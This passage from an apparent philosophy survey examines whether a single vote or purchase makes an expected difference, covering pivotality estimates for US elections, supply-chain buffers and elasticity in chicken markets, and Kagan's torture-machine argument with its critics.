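Barnett argues that the stakes can be high enough. The US government collects about $10,000 in taxes per citizen each year, so if one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the benefit is $500 per citizen, well above what voting costs most people. He accepts that some elections have much less at stake, for example when the candidates' policies are similar or one group's gain is another's loss.

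Barnett derives the chances condition from two assumptions about how everyone else votes. The first, *Partial Unimodality*, is that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share. The second, *Narrow Upsets*, is that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she finishes within ten points of her opponent. To support the second assumption, he looked at the 12 US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the candidate leading the polls lost. The margin was under ten points in 11 of them.

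Suppose there are a million other voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. By Narrow Upsets, there is at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. This range contains about 50,000 possible totals, and by Partial Unimodality a tie is at least as likely as any other total in it. The probability of a tie is therefore at least 0.05/50,000, or 1 in a million. In general, if the underdog's chance is *u*, then *d* is at least 10*u*/*N*. Barnett's bound is five times higher than Ord's because half the probability of an upset now falls within a tenth of the possible upset results. In Brennan's example, with a 10% chance of an upset, Barnett's bound makes a vote worth at least $134.92.

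### The reply to Barnett

In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2023), Liron and Enoch accept Narrow Upsets, the derivation and, for many elections, the stakes condition. They dispute Partial Unimodality, arguing that a forecast can have two peaks with a dip between them at 50%.

In their examples, the favourite polls at 52%. Pollsters may have trouble reaching one group of voters, in which case she will get about 52% if they have corrected for this and about 48% if they haven't. Or 4% of the electorate might follow the advice of a guru who could change his mind, or a terrorist attack just before the election might move about as many votes to her more hawkish opponent. Or the opponent represents a minority that seldom votes, and news of a close race prompts its members to vote. In each case, a result near 48% may be more likely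 than one near 50%.

These cases do show that Partial Unimodality can be false. Barnett had already admitted this for a voter who has two conflicting polls and suspects that one is fraudulent. Ord's proof also fails when there is a peak on each side of the tie. The objection succeeds if the premise has to hold in every competitive election.

A forecast with two peaks is a much weaker objection to Barnett's conclusion than to Partial Unimodality. Suppose the forecast combines two normal curves, centred on 48% and 52%, each with a standard deviation of one point. Partial Unimodality is false if both are reasonably likely, but the combined curve still has a height of about 5.4 at 50%, so the chance of a tie is about 5.4/*n*, well above what the chances condition requires. For the chance to fall below 1/*n*, the standard deviation of each curve would have to be less than about 0.7 points. The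 voter would need to be unsure whether some disruption will happen, yet able to predict the vote very precisely in either case. This is possible with a guru who controls a known bloc of votes. It is less plausible for polling errors or late shocks, because their size is also uncertain, which makes results between the two peaks more likely.

The published evidence does not show that deep dips are common. Liron and Enoch cite research on polling errors, late swings and celebrity endorsements, which shows that forecasts can miss but not that the misses form two separate clusters. Their most direct example is Nate Silver's 2014 forecast for the US Senate, in which Republicans were most likely to end up with 52 seats but more likely to have 49 or 50 than 51. However, a distribution of seats in a chamber is little evidence about vote shares in a single race. Liron and Enoch say they have no evidence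 on how often Partial Unimodality fails.

Liron and Enoch also compare Barnett's mistake with Brennan's, saying that both assume results cluster around the forecast. But Brennan's model fails because its cluster is far too narrow. A single-peaked forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points has the same general shape and gives a sensible answer.

A voter who doesn't know whether there is a dip, or where it lies, would naturally average over the possibilities, which tends to smooth out any dip. Liron and Enoch tentatively object, suggesting that doubt about the shape of a forecast may be a different kind of uncertainty from doubt about the result. But an expected difference uses all of the voter's uncertainty, so she needs a reason to leave some of it out. They make a stronger point when they add that a voter may know enough about her own state or county to know that there is a dip, in which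 case she should use that knowledge.

### Estimates for real elections

Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argue that forecasting models can be used to estimate the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election, even though this has never happened. Where there are many past elections, researchers can also count near misses. An election decided by fewer than 1,000 votes could have ended with any of about 2,000 margins, so each such election counts as roughly 1/2,000 of a tie. There have been too few presidential elections to use this method, and the electoral college complicates the estimate. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. A voter is therefore pivotal only if her state is tied and its electoral votes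 decide the national result.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance for the 2008 contest between Barack Obama and John McCain. They started from a forecast made on 24 October, less than two weeks before the election, and simulated the result 10,000 times in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The simulations allowed for national swings, so that polling errors in different states tended to go the same way. For each state they then did two calculations:

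1. They counted how often the state's electoral votes were needed for victory, given the results everywhere else.
2. Looking only at those simulations, they found the average and spread of the state's vote margin, and from these the probability of an exact tie.

Multiplying the two numbers gives the chance that a vote in that state is pivotal. New Hampshire's electoral votes had a less than 1% chance of being needed, but if they were, the chance of a tie there was about 1 in 70,000. California's had an 18% chance of being needed, with only about a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie in that case. Voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had the highest chance of being pivotal, at about 1 in 10 million. The average across all voters was about 1 in 60 million, which is roughly twice 1/*n* with around 130 million people voting.

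Gelman and colleagues model vote counting with a grey area, in which each vote slightly changes the chance of getting a recount, avoiding one or winning one. They find that a vote's overall effect is about the same as if it mattered only in an exact tie. This answers the occasional objection that one vote can never decide a large election because a result that close would lead to a recount or a lawsuit. Blurring the threshold made similarly little difference to the appeal.

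Pierre-Antoine Kremp applied the same method to his 2016 election-day forecast. A vote's chance of being decisive was highest in New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 1 million, and was about 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania. These figures are higher than in 2008 because he forecast a greater chance of a close result in these states.

In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) estimated that a vote in Pennsylvania had about a 1 in 3 million chance of changing the result, and a typical swing-state vote about 1 in 6 million. He explained that the chance would be roughly 1 in 100,000 only if the election were certain to be as close as recent ones, which fewer than 100,000 votes had decided. When he repeated the calculation a week before the election, his estimate for Pennsylvania rose to about 1 in 1 million, because the race was still close and the state still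 looked the most likely to decide it.

All these figures depend on the forecast as well as the election. A forecaster who gives each candidate a 50% chance may expect a very close result, or a clear win without knowing for whom. The chance of a tie is much higher in the first case.

### Safe states

In a safe state, where one party is almost certain to win, a vote is far less likely to matter. A tie there is unlikely, and if one did happen, it would probably be part of a national landslide in which the state's electoral votes were not needed. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give the example of Utah, which will almost certainly vote strongly Republican if the national race is close enough for its electoral votes to matter.

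In Kremp's 2016 forecast, California's electoral votes were critical in 61% of simulations, more than any other state's. But in those simulations the chance of a tie in California was only 1 in 4 billion, so a vote there had about a 1-in-7-billion chance of deciding the election. In Oklahoma the chance was about 1 in 30 billion.

The table shows what these chances would be worth if the better candidate's victory were worth $30 billion, or about $100 per American. The estimates already give how much one extra vote raises a candidate's chance of winning, so they do not need to be halved to account for ties.

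| Election and voter | Chance of changing the result | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, average voter | 1 in 60 million | $500 |
| 2008, New Mexico | 1 in 10 million | $3,000 |
| 2008, New York, California or Texas | near 1 in 1 billion | about $30 |
| 2016, New Hampshire | 1 in 1 million | $30,000 |
| 2016, California | 1 in 7 billion | about $4 |
| 2016, Oklahoma | 1 in 30 billion | $1 |
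| 2024, Pennsylvania (early estimate) | 1 in 3 million | $10,000 |

In 2008, about 130 million people voted on a $30 billion outcome, so the proportional value of a vote was about $230. The average voter's expected difference is about twice that, but few voters are close to the average. A voter in New Mexico has about thirteen times the proportional value, and one in California has about an eighth of it. The expected-value reply therefore holds reasonably well for the electorate as a whole but fails for many individual voters, who know that their state is not close to a tie.

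The lowest estimates are the least reliable, as with the appeal's most distant threshold, because they depend on the extreme tail of the forecast. Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a distribution with thicker tails than the normal curve to allow for unexpected shocks. This changed the estimate only from 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Ohio, but raised it from 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Utah and from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹² for the District of Columbia.

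A single-peaked forecast doesn't guarantee a safe-state voter a 1/*n* chance of being pivotal either. In a comment on his post about Ord's proof, Gelman points out that 1/*n* is not a lower bound on the chance of a tie in California, which reasonable models put far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with the proof, because the proof's lower bound falls with the underdog's chance of winning.

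### Doubt about which side is better

So far the voter has been right about which candidate is better. If she may be wrong, her vote could also do harm by helping the worse candidate win. Let *q* be the probability that she has picked the better side, and let Δ be the amount by which her vote raises her candidate's chance of winning. With probability *q* the vote is worth +Δ*V*, and with probability 1 − *q* it is worth −Δ*V*. Its expected difference is therefore

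*q* × Δ*V* − (1 − *q*) × Δ*V* = (2*q* − 1) × Δ*V*.

A voter who is certain that her candidate is better keeps the full value of the expected difference. If she is 90% sure, she keeps 80% of it, at 75% half, at 60% a fifth, and at 50% nothing. Below 50% the expected difference is negative, and she would do better to abstain or vote for the other side. A New Mexico voter in 2008 who was 60% sure would have had an expected difference of $600 instead of $3,000.

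Liron and Enoch mention this problem but set it aside, referring to a critique by Brennan and Christopher Freiman that focuses on it. Barnett also sets it aside by assuming a well-informed voter, because he is asking whether voting is rational given the beliefs a person ought to have. For an actual voter, the correction changes his stakes condition to (2*q* − 1) × *b* > 2*c*. If the benefit per citizen, *b*, is $500 and voting costs her $20 worth of time, she only has to be more than 54% sure that her candidate is better. If the benefit is $50 per citizen, she has to be more than 90% sure.

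The formula assumes that the better side's victory is worth the same whichever side is better. If a voter thinks her candidate would do a little good but the opponent might be disastrous, she has to weigh the two possibilities separately. Strictly, *q* should also be her confidence given that everyone else is evenly divided, because that is when her vote matters. If she is confident partly because most people agree with her, she should use a lower *q*, since a tie would remove that reason for confidence.

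## Buffers and known distance from the threshold

A voter in a safe state knows that the total will be far from a tie, so she has little chance of being pivotal. Budolfson argues that shoppers are usually in a similar position. They may not know where the thresholds are, but he thinks they know enough about supply chains to be confident that one purchase won't trigger any of them. If he is right, the expected-value reply fails for consumer purchases, the case its defenders discuss most.

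His main example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so Richard prints far more than he needs. For many years he has printed 20,000 at the start of each month and sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the leftovers at close to cost to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. The paper is so thin that unsold shirts fall apart after a month, so none carry over. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. Otherwise he will print 20,000 again.

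Richard's business has an exact threshold, and crossing it adds 5,000 shirts, so a purchase with a 1-in-5,000 chance of being pivotal would have an expected effect of one shirt. But a purchase is pivotal only if the other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts, which is 2,000 more than Richard's best month in years. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect is "essentially zero". If monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 80 billion, the same as for the appeal that needs 8,000 gifts. Even if there were a 1% chance that the forecast is worthless and any total up to 20,000 is equally likely, the expected effect would rise only to about 0.0025 shirts.

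As Budolfson describes the business, Richard prints 20,000 shirts however few he sells, so even a boycott by every customer would change nothing. The example becomes an inefficacy problem if we add that Richard would close the business if nobody bought his shirts. In that case, 15,000 purchases keep 20,000 shirts a month in production, an average effect of about 1.3 shirts per purchase, while the expected difference any one purchase makes is close to zero.

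### The invalid argument and the unsound one

Budolfson uses the example against two reconstructions of the reasoning in Singer, Norcross and Kagan. He calls this one the Invalid Argument:

1. Some number of people, within a large range of *n*, will act in a certain way, and *n* such acts together would have effect *E*.
2. You do not know how many people will act.
3. Therefore your own act has an expected effect of *E*/*n*.

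An argument is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Richard's customer does not know how many shirts other people will buy this month, but he knows that the number will almost certainly be thousands below the threshold. The premises can all be true when he knows this, but the conclusion does not take it into account.

A more charitable version, which Budolfson calls the Unsound Argument, rules such knowledge out:

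1. *n* people are acting in a certain way, and their acts together have effect *E*, so the average effect is *E*/*n*.
2. You have no further evidence about the expected effect of your own act.
3. Therefore your own act has an expected effect of *E*/*n*.

Budolfson allows that this might be reasonable for someone who knew only the average. He objects that premise 2 is generally false, because people have evidence about how elections and markets work.

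He concludes that the chance of triggering an effect depends somewhat on how many people are involved, but much more on the expected distance between the current total and the nearest tipping point. The appeal to 10,000 people supports this, because the expected difference made by a gift fell sharply as the threshold moved away from the forecast. Pessimists about AI alignment can reason similarly if they think a solution is very far off.

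### Beef, chicken and electricity

The T-shirt case shows that the arithmetic does not always work where there are thresholds. Its relevance to buying chicken depends on how closely real markets resemble Richard's basement operation.

Budolfson points to meat that passes its sell-by date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and then goes to a dog-food plant or becomes feed for other animals. He thinks each stage between the shopper and the farm reliably has some slack of this kind. In his view, the reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. If a shopper can be sure that every stage has some slack, her chance of affecting the farm quickly becomes "nearly infinitesimal".

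He also argues that farmers pay little attention to small changes in price. American ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and accept whatever price the animals fetch. If conditions get worse, they may feed the herd less or send it to slaughter early. Ranchers who lease government land buy up a limited number of grazing permits and graze as many animals as the permits allow. So even if one shopper somehow changed the price of cattle by a cent, herds would hardly change. In the poultry industry, according to Budolfson, profits depend mostly on the cost of inputs such as feed and fuel.

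His other example is electricity. He rewrites Norcross's argument with 250,000 power users in place of 250 million chicken eaters, and treats the result as obviously wrong. Switching off the lights at home changes the local voltage too little for a power company to measure. It also changes the meter reading, but that change disappears when the company adds up its customers' readings.

This example is weaker than the ones about meat. Most grids store little of the electricity they carry, so power stations must match demand almost moment to moment, and there is no unsold stock to absorb a difference. Rounding doesn't remove the expected effect either, for the same reason as in Kagan's crate example. If a company rounds total consumption to the nearest thousand units, using one unit less has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of lowering the rounded figure by 1,000.

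### Which buffers absorb a purchase

McMullen and Halteman accept that supply chains contain buffers, but deny that a shopper can infer from this how close she is to a threshold. The important factor is how the buffer's managers respond to sales.

Suppose Kagan's butcher keeps ten spare chickens and orders a crate of 25 whenever his stock falls to ten. He still orders one crate for every 25 sales. The reserve changes which sale triggers the order but not how often he orders, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken. McMullen and Halteman describe an egg producer who refills a local warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The warehouse is a very large buffer, but it only makes each order larger and less frequent.

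A fixed amount of waste doesn't change the expected effect of a purchase either. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) compare two imaginary grocery stores in *Counting Your Chickens*. Frugalmart orders as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more and throws away or resells the surplus. ProdigalCo's orders still rise and fall with sales just as Frugalmart's do. If waste grows with sales, a purchase does more damage. A shop that orders 11 chickens for every 10 it sells orders 1.1 more chickens for each additional chicken it sells.

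A buffer does absorb purchases if nobody adjusts supply in response to sales. If the butcher takes 40 chickens every morning and throws away whatever is left at night, no sale can change his order, so there is no threshold to cross. McMullen and Halteman give the example of a government that buys unsold produce to keep prices up, so that farmers can carry on producing as demand falls. They add that governments have largely abandoned such schemes over the last twenty years, and that even these schemes only delayed the response to demand.

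A single purchase can also have no chance of changing later orders. Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* (2020), discusses Harris and Galvin's example of the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's in Kingman, Arizona, at 3 a.m., seconds before closing. If the customer could be certain that buying it would affect neither the restaurant's orders nor anyone's later behaviour, Norcross agrees that she would have no animal-welfare reason not to buy it. He is fairly sure he has never been in such a situation.

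Richard does respond to sales, but only if they leave a range that they have stayed within for years. His case also depends on unsold shirts falling apart. If they lasted, he would have about 5,000 left over every month and would soon need to print fewer. Each sale would then bring the next printing a little closer, whatever that month's total. McMullen and Halteman likewise point out that an unsold chicken stays in the shop's inventory and may affect the next order or the one after that, whereas a surplus vote doesn't count towards the next election. Fresh meat spoils, which limits this effect, but a shop that keeps throwing meat away has a reason to order less.

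### How production responds to demand

McMullen and Halteman describe how a lost sale could affect a farm. Supermarket checkouts record each purchase and reorder automatically, so when one customer stops buying chickens, the store orders them a little more slowly, and at some point a delivery comes a day later. The distributor, who also tracks sales, eventually delays a flock or gives farmers one fewer contract. A large American grower produces about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest possible adjustment is to delay one grower's flock by a day, a purchase has about a 1-in-900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

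They also answer the evidence about ranchers. In a competitive industry, each farm is too small to influence the price, so most farms do best to fill their land or sheds and absorb a small loss when prices fall. When demand drops, production falls because some farmers who are barely making a living lose a contract, switch to another kind of farming or sell their land. This takes perhaps six months to a year. Budolfson may therefore be right about the typical rancher but wrong about the industry. His point about grazing permits is harder to answer this way. If permits are scarce and ranchers always use them fully, the number of cattle on that land does not depend on demand, and any adjustment has to happen elsewhere.

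The effect of not buying a chicken on production also depends on other shoppers, because lower demand reduces the price and some people then buy more. McMullen and Halteman think this effect fades in the long run, as prices come to depend on production costs, so they expect close to one fewer chicken produced for every chicken not bought. Isaacs and colleagues use a lower figure of 0.76, an estimate for chicken by Norwood and Lusk (2011). Economists call this ratio the cumulative elasticity, the change in the quantity a market ends up producing and selling for each unit change in demand. If people bought a million fewer chickens at current prices, production would fall by about 760,000 once prices had adjusted.

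The estimate of 0.76 is better evidence than the prediction of nearly one, which comes mainly from economic theory. McMullen and Halteman acknowledge that the long-run supply response is hard to measure and that accurate studies of particular industries are lacking. Both figures also describe large changes in demand, whereas Budolfson's objection is about one purchase.

Norcross argues from an extreme case in which the directors of Perdue Farms, a large American chicken company, learn that customers bought about ten million of its birds this year and decide to raise another two billion. No real company would do this, so production must respond to demand at some point. This is true, but Budolfson never denied it, and Richard would also print more shirts if enough people bought them. Norcross then says that the expected effect is zero only if we are certain that no threshold will be crossed.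 This is also true, but it doesn't help much, because Richard's customer lacks that certainty and the expected effect of his purchase is still far too small to matter.

Norcross is more persuasive about how small the effect would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose market slack means that 50,000 people have to give up chicken before production falls by 250,000 birds a year, instead of the 10,000 people in his original example. Those 50,000 people used to eat 1.25 million birds a year, so each bird they give up spares a fifth of a bird in expectation. Norcross is willing to suppose the fraction is only a twentieth. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, and a twentieth of that is just over two days. He thinks two days of such a life are clearly worse than missing the pleasure of eating one chicken. For anyone who agrees, slack would have to reduce the expected effect by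 much more than a factor of twenty to make a difference.

### From a million purchases to one

Isaacs and colleagues try to connect the evidence about large changes to the effect of a single purchase. They accept the T-shirt case, and they agree that the chance of affecting *n* chickens is not generally 1/*n*. But suppose that a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, would add 760,000 chickens to production. Adding the purchases one at a time gives a million separate effects, which must average 0.76 chickens, so they cannot all be close to zero.

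The first purchase might still do nothing if the effects came only after hundreds of thousands of others had used up the buffers. Isaacs and colleagues find this hard to believe. A million extra chickens in a week is fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand. The first purchase could matter far less than later ones only if three more sales transformed the situation in a shop, or if the effect of buying a chicken there depended heavily on what happened in thousands of distant shops.

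They use a similar argument against the idea that a signal gets lost along a long supply chain. If retailers sent changes in their orders to wholesalers by carrier pigeon, and wholesalers sent theirs to farms by skywriting, with a 10% chance of success at each stage, one changed order would have a 1% chance of reaching the farm. Of a million changed orders, about 1% would get through. Random losses reduce the expected effect of one purchase and the average effect of many by the same factor, so heavy losses would show up as a very low elasticity.

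Their other argument allows production to rise in large, uneven jumps. For illustration, they suppose that a shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. She can't tell where the total will fall in relation to any jump, and her uncertainty evens the jumps out. Under this forecast, there is at most a 4% chance that the total falls within any particular range one million birds wide. If a million extra purchases have an expected effect of 760,000 birds, and never more than two million, the expected effect of one purchase is at least

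0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens.

By the same formula, this guarantee holds until the standard deviation falls to about a million birds. At that point, the shopper could forecast national consumption to within about 0.01%.

The calculation treats all purchases as interchangeable, so only the national total matters. But someone who works in a shop and knows its sales and ordering rules may have good reason to think that a purchase there changes nothing. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge such a case, but their claim is about ordinary shoppers, who know very little about the shop and even less about its suppliers.

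Even in some examples meant to support Budolfson, a purchase has a sizeable expected effect. Michaelson, in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens only if he sells at least 23 in a day. Other customers' purchases follow the total of two twelve-sided dice, so a typical day has about 13 sales. Michaelson says that days on which one more sale triggers the order will be exceedingly rare, and that the expected harm of a purchase is far less than that of killing one chicken. But the dice total exactly 22 in 3 of the 144 possible rolls, so a purchase has a 1-in-48 chance of adding 25 chickens to the butcher's orders, which is about half a chicken in expectation.

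In a stricter example from Andrew Chignell, an imaginary restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month to make just under 20 million sandwiches. It cuts the order to 995,000 only if demand falls below 19.9 million sandwiches, and demand has stayed between 19.9 and 20 million every month for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying twenty sandwiches, the equivalent of one chicken, still has an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens. A record of only 120 months leaves a small chance that demand will fall outside that range next month. They say the effect would drop below 0.001 chickens only if a customer were more than 99% sure that the chain will need between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

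*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* describes attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference as "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". "Inconclusive" seems fair for any exact figure, since nobody has observed the effect of one purchase on a farm. But that uncertainty is harder to defend as a reason for putting the expected effect near zero. A sceptic who accepts the elasticity estimate has to explain why an ordinary purchase contributes so little to the effect, and slack alone doesn't explain it.

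### When too few people could ever act

Richard Yetter Chappell, in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), doubts that real consumption is predictable enough for Budolfson's argument. Social movements encourage people to eat less factory-farmed meat, and someone considering this for moral reasons should expect that others may be too. She then can't be so sure that the total will stay far from a threshold. This is a reason to widen the forecast by an amount that depends on the size of the movement. However, a few thousand new vegetarians would not make the sales of Richard, the T-shirt seller, unpredictable if none of them bought T-shirts.

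Chappell also proposes a test for whether buffers are a problem for consequentialism. The test compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffer and cross the next threshold with the number who would be willing to do so if morality required it. If too few are willing, conscientious people are as powerless together as each of them is alone. If enough are willing, Chappell thinks no one has grounds for special confidence that the buffer will hold.

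Suppose Richard would print only 10,000 shirts a month if sales fell below 10,000. About 5,000 of his 15,000 customers would have to stop buying before he made that cut. If only 500 object to the shirts, he would print just as many even if all 500 stopped buying. The verdict on each objector's choice therefore agrees with the verdict on the group's, so consequentialism has not failed by its own standards.

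In this case Chappell accepts Budolfson's arithmetic but disputes its importance. The expected difference of one person's boycott is close to zero, whatever the average effect of the purchases. That answers the charge that consequentialism defeats itself, but it does not defend the claim that the expected difference is close to the average effect. Nor does it satisfy someone who thinks that buying the shirts is wrong even when 500 people cannot stop them being made. Budolfson's wider complaint is that consequentialists cannot condemn such purchases, although they want to.

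The test is less convincing when enough people are willing to act. Suppose 8,000 customers would stop buying if they thought it would help, but each has seen years of steady sales and expects the others to keep buying. Each then has a negligible chance of being pivotal. If boycotting is any burden to them, each should keep buying according to the expected-value calculation, although together they could halve Richard's output. The same problem arises for the appeal that needs 6,500 gifts.

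Chappell's reasoning works better if the 8,000 know about one another, because that knowledge is evidence that sales may fall. Without it, they can infer little from willingness about what will happen. The mismatch between what each person should do and what the group should do can therefore remain even when the test is applied, and the expected-value reply does not remove it.

### Why each system needs its own evidence

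Many of Budolfson's critics accept that the reply needs facts about the system. McMullen and Halteman agree that a consumer's power depends on economic circumstances, and Aylsworth and Pham argue that it is as hasty to say the calculation never favours giving up meat as to say it always does. Michaelson describes two imaginary companies. Chicken Angel raises one bird for each order it receives. Chicken Demon's billionaire owner enjoys killing chickens and raises as many as resources allow, even at a loss, so no customer can affect the number. Michaelson suspects that the real market is closer to Chicken Demon than people assume, but an elasticity of 0.76 puts it much closer to Chicken Angel.

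Budolfson points out an uncomfortable consequence of this dependence on facts. Farmers who wanted to protect their sales in a society of utilitarians could raise and waste more animals until no single purchase affected production. Buying meat would then be acceptable on utilitarian grounds because the farmers had behaved worse. A consequentialist can condemn the farmers but has to accept that the purchase is permissible.

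For other systems, the evidence includes whether results have changed with contributions in the past, whether surplus contributions carry over, and how accurately anyone can forecast the total. Chicken farming differs from Richard's business on the first point. His output has not changed for years, whereas American hatcheries hatched 8.32 billion eggs for meat chickens in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017, according to US Department of Agriculture figures that Isaacs and colleagues cite.

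## Outcomes with no clear threshold

Every calculation so far, even for a blurred or unknown threshold, assumes that one more contribution can change how good or bad the outcome is. Kagan's torture machine seems to break this assumption, because no single switch appears to change what the victim feels. Kagan accepts that such a case would be a serious problem for consequentialism, but he argues that it is logically impossible.

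### Kagan's proof

The proof is by contradiction. Let setting 0 be the machine with every switch off, setting 1 the machine with one switch on, and so on up to setting 1,000. Suppose that every setting after 0 feels exactly like the one before it.

1. At setting 0 the victim is in no pain. If someone asks whether he is in pain, he answers "no".
2. Setting 1 feels the same as setting 0, so he would answer "no" there too.
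3. Setting 2 feels the same as setting 1, so he would again answer "no", and the same step applies all the way up.
4. He would therefore answer "no" at setting 1,000.
5. But at setting 1,000 he is in tremendous pain and would answer "yes".

At least one setting must therefore feel different from the one before, contrary to the supposition. The answers are those the victim would give if the machine were at each setting, because a constant current may hurt more the longer it runs.

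Kagan expects the victim's answer to change gradually, from confident denial of pain to hesitant denial, then to doubt, then to talk of very mild discomfort. His argument requires only a first setting at which the victim shows some hesitation. The victim might also miss the difference when he compares settings 66 and 67 directly, yet notice that 67 feels different from setting 0 while 66 does not. If someone refuses to call this difference perceptible, Kagan is content to say that the victim feels different at the two settings.

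Kagan applies the same reasoning to smoke that only darkens the sky. People report a blue sky when there is no smoke and a grey one when there is a lot, so at some point an extra particle must change how the sky looks. He concludes that all collective cases are triggering cases, though some have many small triggers and others a few large ones.

### Nefsky's reply

Nefsky's 2011 reply, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, concerns outcomes with fuzzy boundaries. In one of her examples, which Hedden quotes, two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water. A division is fair if it is approximately even. Giving one side a few more drops does not make the division unfair, or even less fair in any sense that matters, but moving enough drops does. Vance (2025) quotes her as writing that in such cases "no single act serves as a trigger".

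Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* that Nefsky finds two versions of the proof and a different fault in each. The direct version leaves out the victim's answers. He has no pain at setting 0 and no switch adds any, so he has none at setting 1,000, which is absurd. Nefsky objects that this argument has the same form as the sorites paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so apparently no pile is a heap. Philosophers disagree about where that reasoning fails, and many would not infer that some exact grain creates a heap. Nefsky says that Kagan treats a sorites argument "as though it were a simple reductio proof" that vague boundaries are impossible.

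Kagan denies that his argument applies to the sorites paradox. He says the paradox requires only that one grain cannot turn a non-heap into a heap, which is compatible with the grain making a perceptible difference. He is right about heaps, because the number of grains is precise even though the word "heap" is vague. Nefsky's objection leaves open whether pain has a similarly precise underlying quantity.

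The behavioural version relies on the victim's answers. He says "no" at one end and "yes" at the other, so his answer must change somewhere in between. Nefsky accepts this but asks why the victim's reports should be "perfect indicators of differences in his sensations". Hedden suggests they might not be, since tissue damage could affect what the victim says without affecting what he feels.

She also points out that a feeling can change without getting worse. Kagan's proof establishes at most that some setting feels different from the one before, but a consequentialist needs to show that the outcome is worse.

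These objections show gaps in the proof, but they do not show that a machine like Kagan's is possible. Nefsky thinks there can be a reason to contribute even when contributing makes no difference, so she does not need Kagan's conclusion to condemn the torturers.

### Noisy reports

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy published a more careful version of the argument in 1997. As Hedden describes it, the victim has unlimited time with the machine. He tries each setting repeatedly and writes down the best description he can of how painful it is each time. His answers may vary even at the same setting, so only the long-run pattern matters. Kagan gives a similar illustration, in which the victim reports mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven at the next.

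Suppose the chance that the victim reports pain rises from zero at setting 0 to 100% at setting 1,000. Each switch then raises that chance by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Telling a 50% chance from a 50.1% chance would take roughly two million trials at each setting, so a victim who compares two neighbouring settings a few times will find no difference, even if there is one. If worse reports mean worse pain, turning on a switch causes a small expected harm.

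The argument requires only that at least one pair of neighbouring settings differs, and the average does not imply that every switch shifts the probability. This limitation is minor because a torturer who doesn't know which switches matter still has some chance of controlling one of them. Nefsky's doubt about the victim's reports is more serious. Repeated trials cancel random errors, but if something the victim doesn't feel influences his answers, it will also influence the long-run pattern. Hedden adds that two settings could feel different and still be equally painful, just as two different paintings can be equally beautiful.

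### Comparing the pain itself

Hedden's own argument, which does not use reports, is that at least one setting must differ in painfulness from the one before. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second is exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0, which it isn't.

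Being unable to tell two states apart is not transitive in the same way, because the victim may be unable to distinguish any setting from the next yet easily distinguish the first from the last. Hedden compares pain with temperature, where nobody would define "exactly as hot" to mean that a thermometer shows no difference. He also argues that undetected differences in pain can matter morally. An animal that cannot judge its own states could not tell slight pain from severe pain in this sense, but severe pain would still be worse for it.

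Hedden distinguishes his argument from the sorites paradox, which it may resemble, because his argument is about how painful a setting is rather than whether it is painful. It is hard to believe that one switch turns a painless setting into a painful one, but much easier to believe that neighbouring settings differ very slightly in how painful they are. He allows that there may be no fact about where the differences lie, as long as it is definitely true that not all the settings are equally painful.

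The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) likewise holds that descriptions of these cases are always mistaken, because either many contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. Vance, by contrast, accepts the odd result that no torturer causes any harm, and holds that there is no determinate point at which the victim's pain increases. Hedden's argument seems stronger, because Vance has to explain how a thousand turns of the dial can add so much pain when no single turn adds any.

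### Barnett's free lunches

A critic could still reject Hedden's premise about "exactly as painful". Barnett had already given an argument that does not rely on this premise, and he designed it to avoid Nefsky's objections to proofs like Kagan's. Using Parfit's example of the thirsty travellers, he supposes that adding or removing one drop of water can never change how much a person suffers, and asks what would follow.

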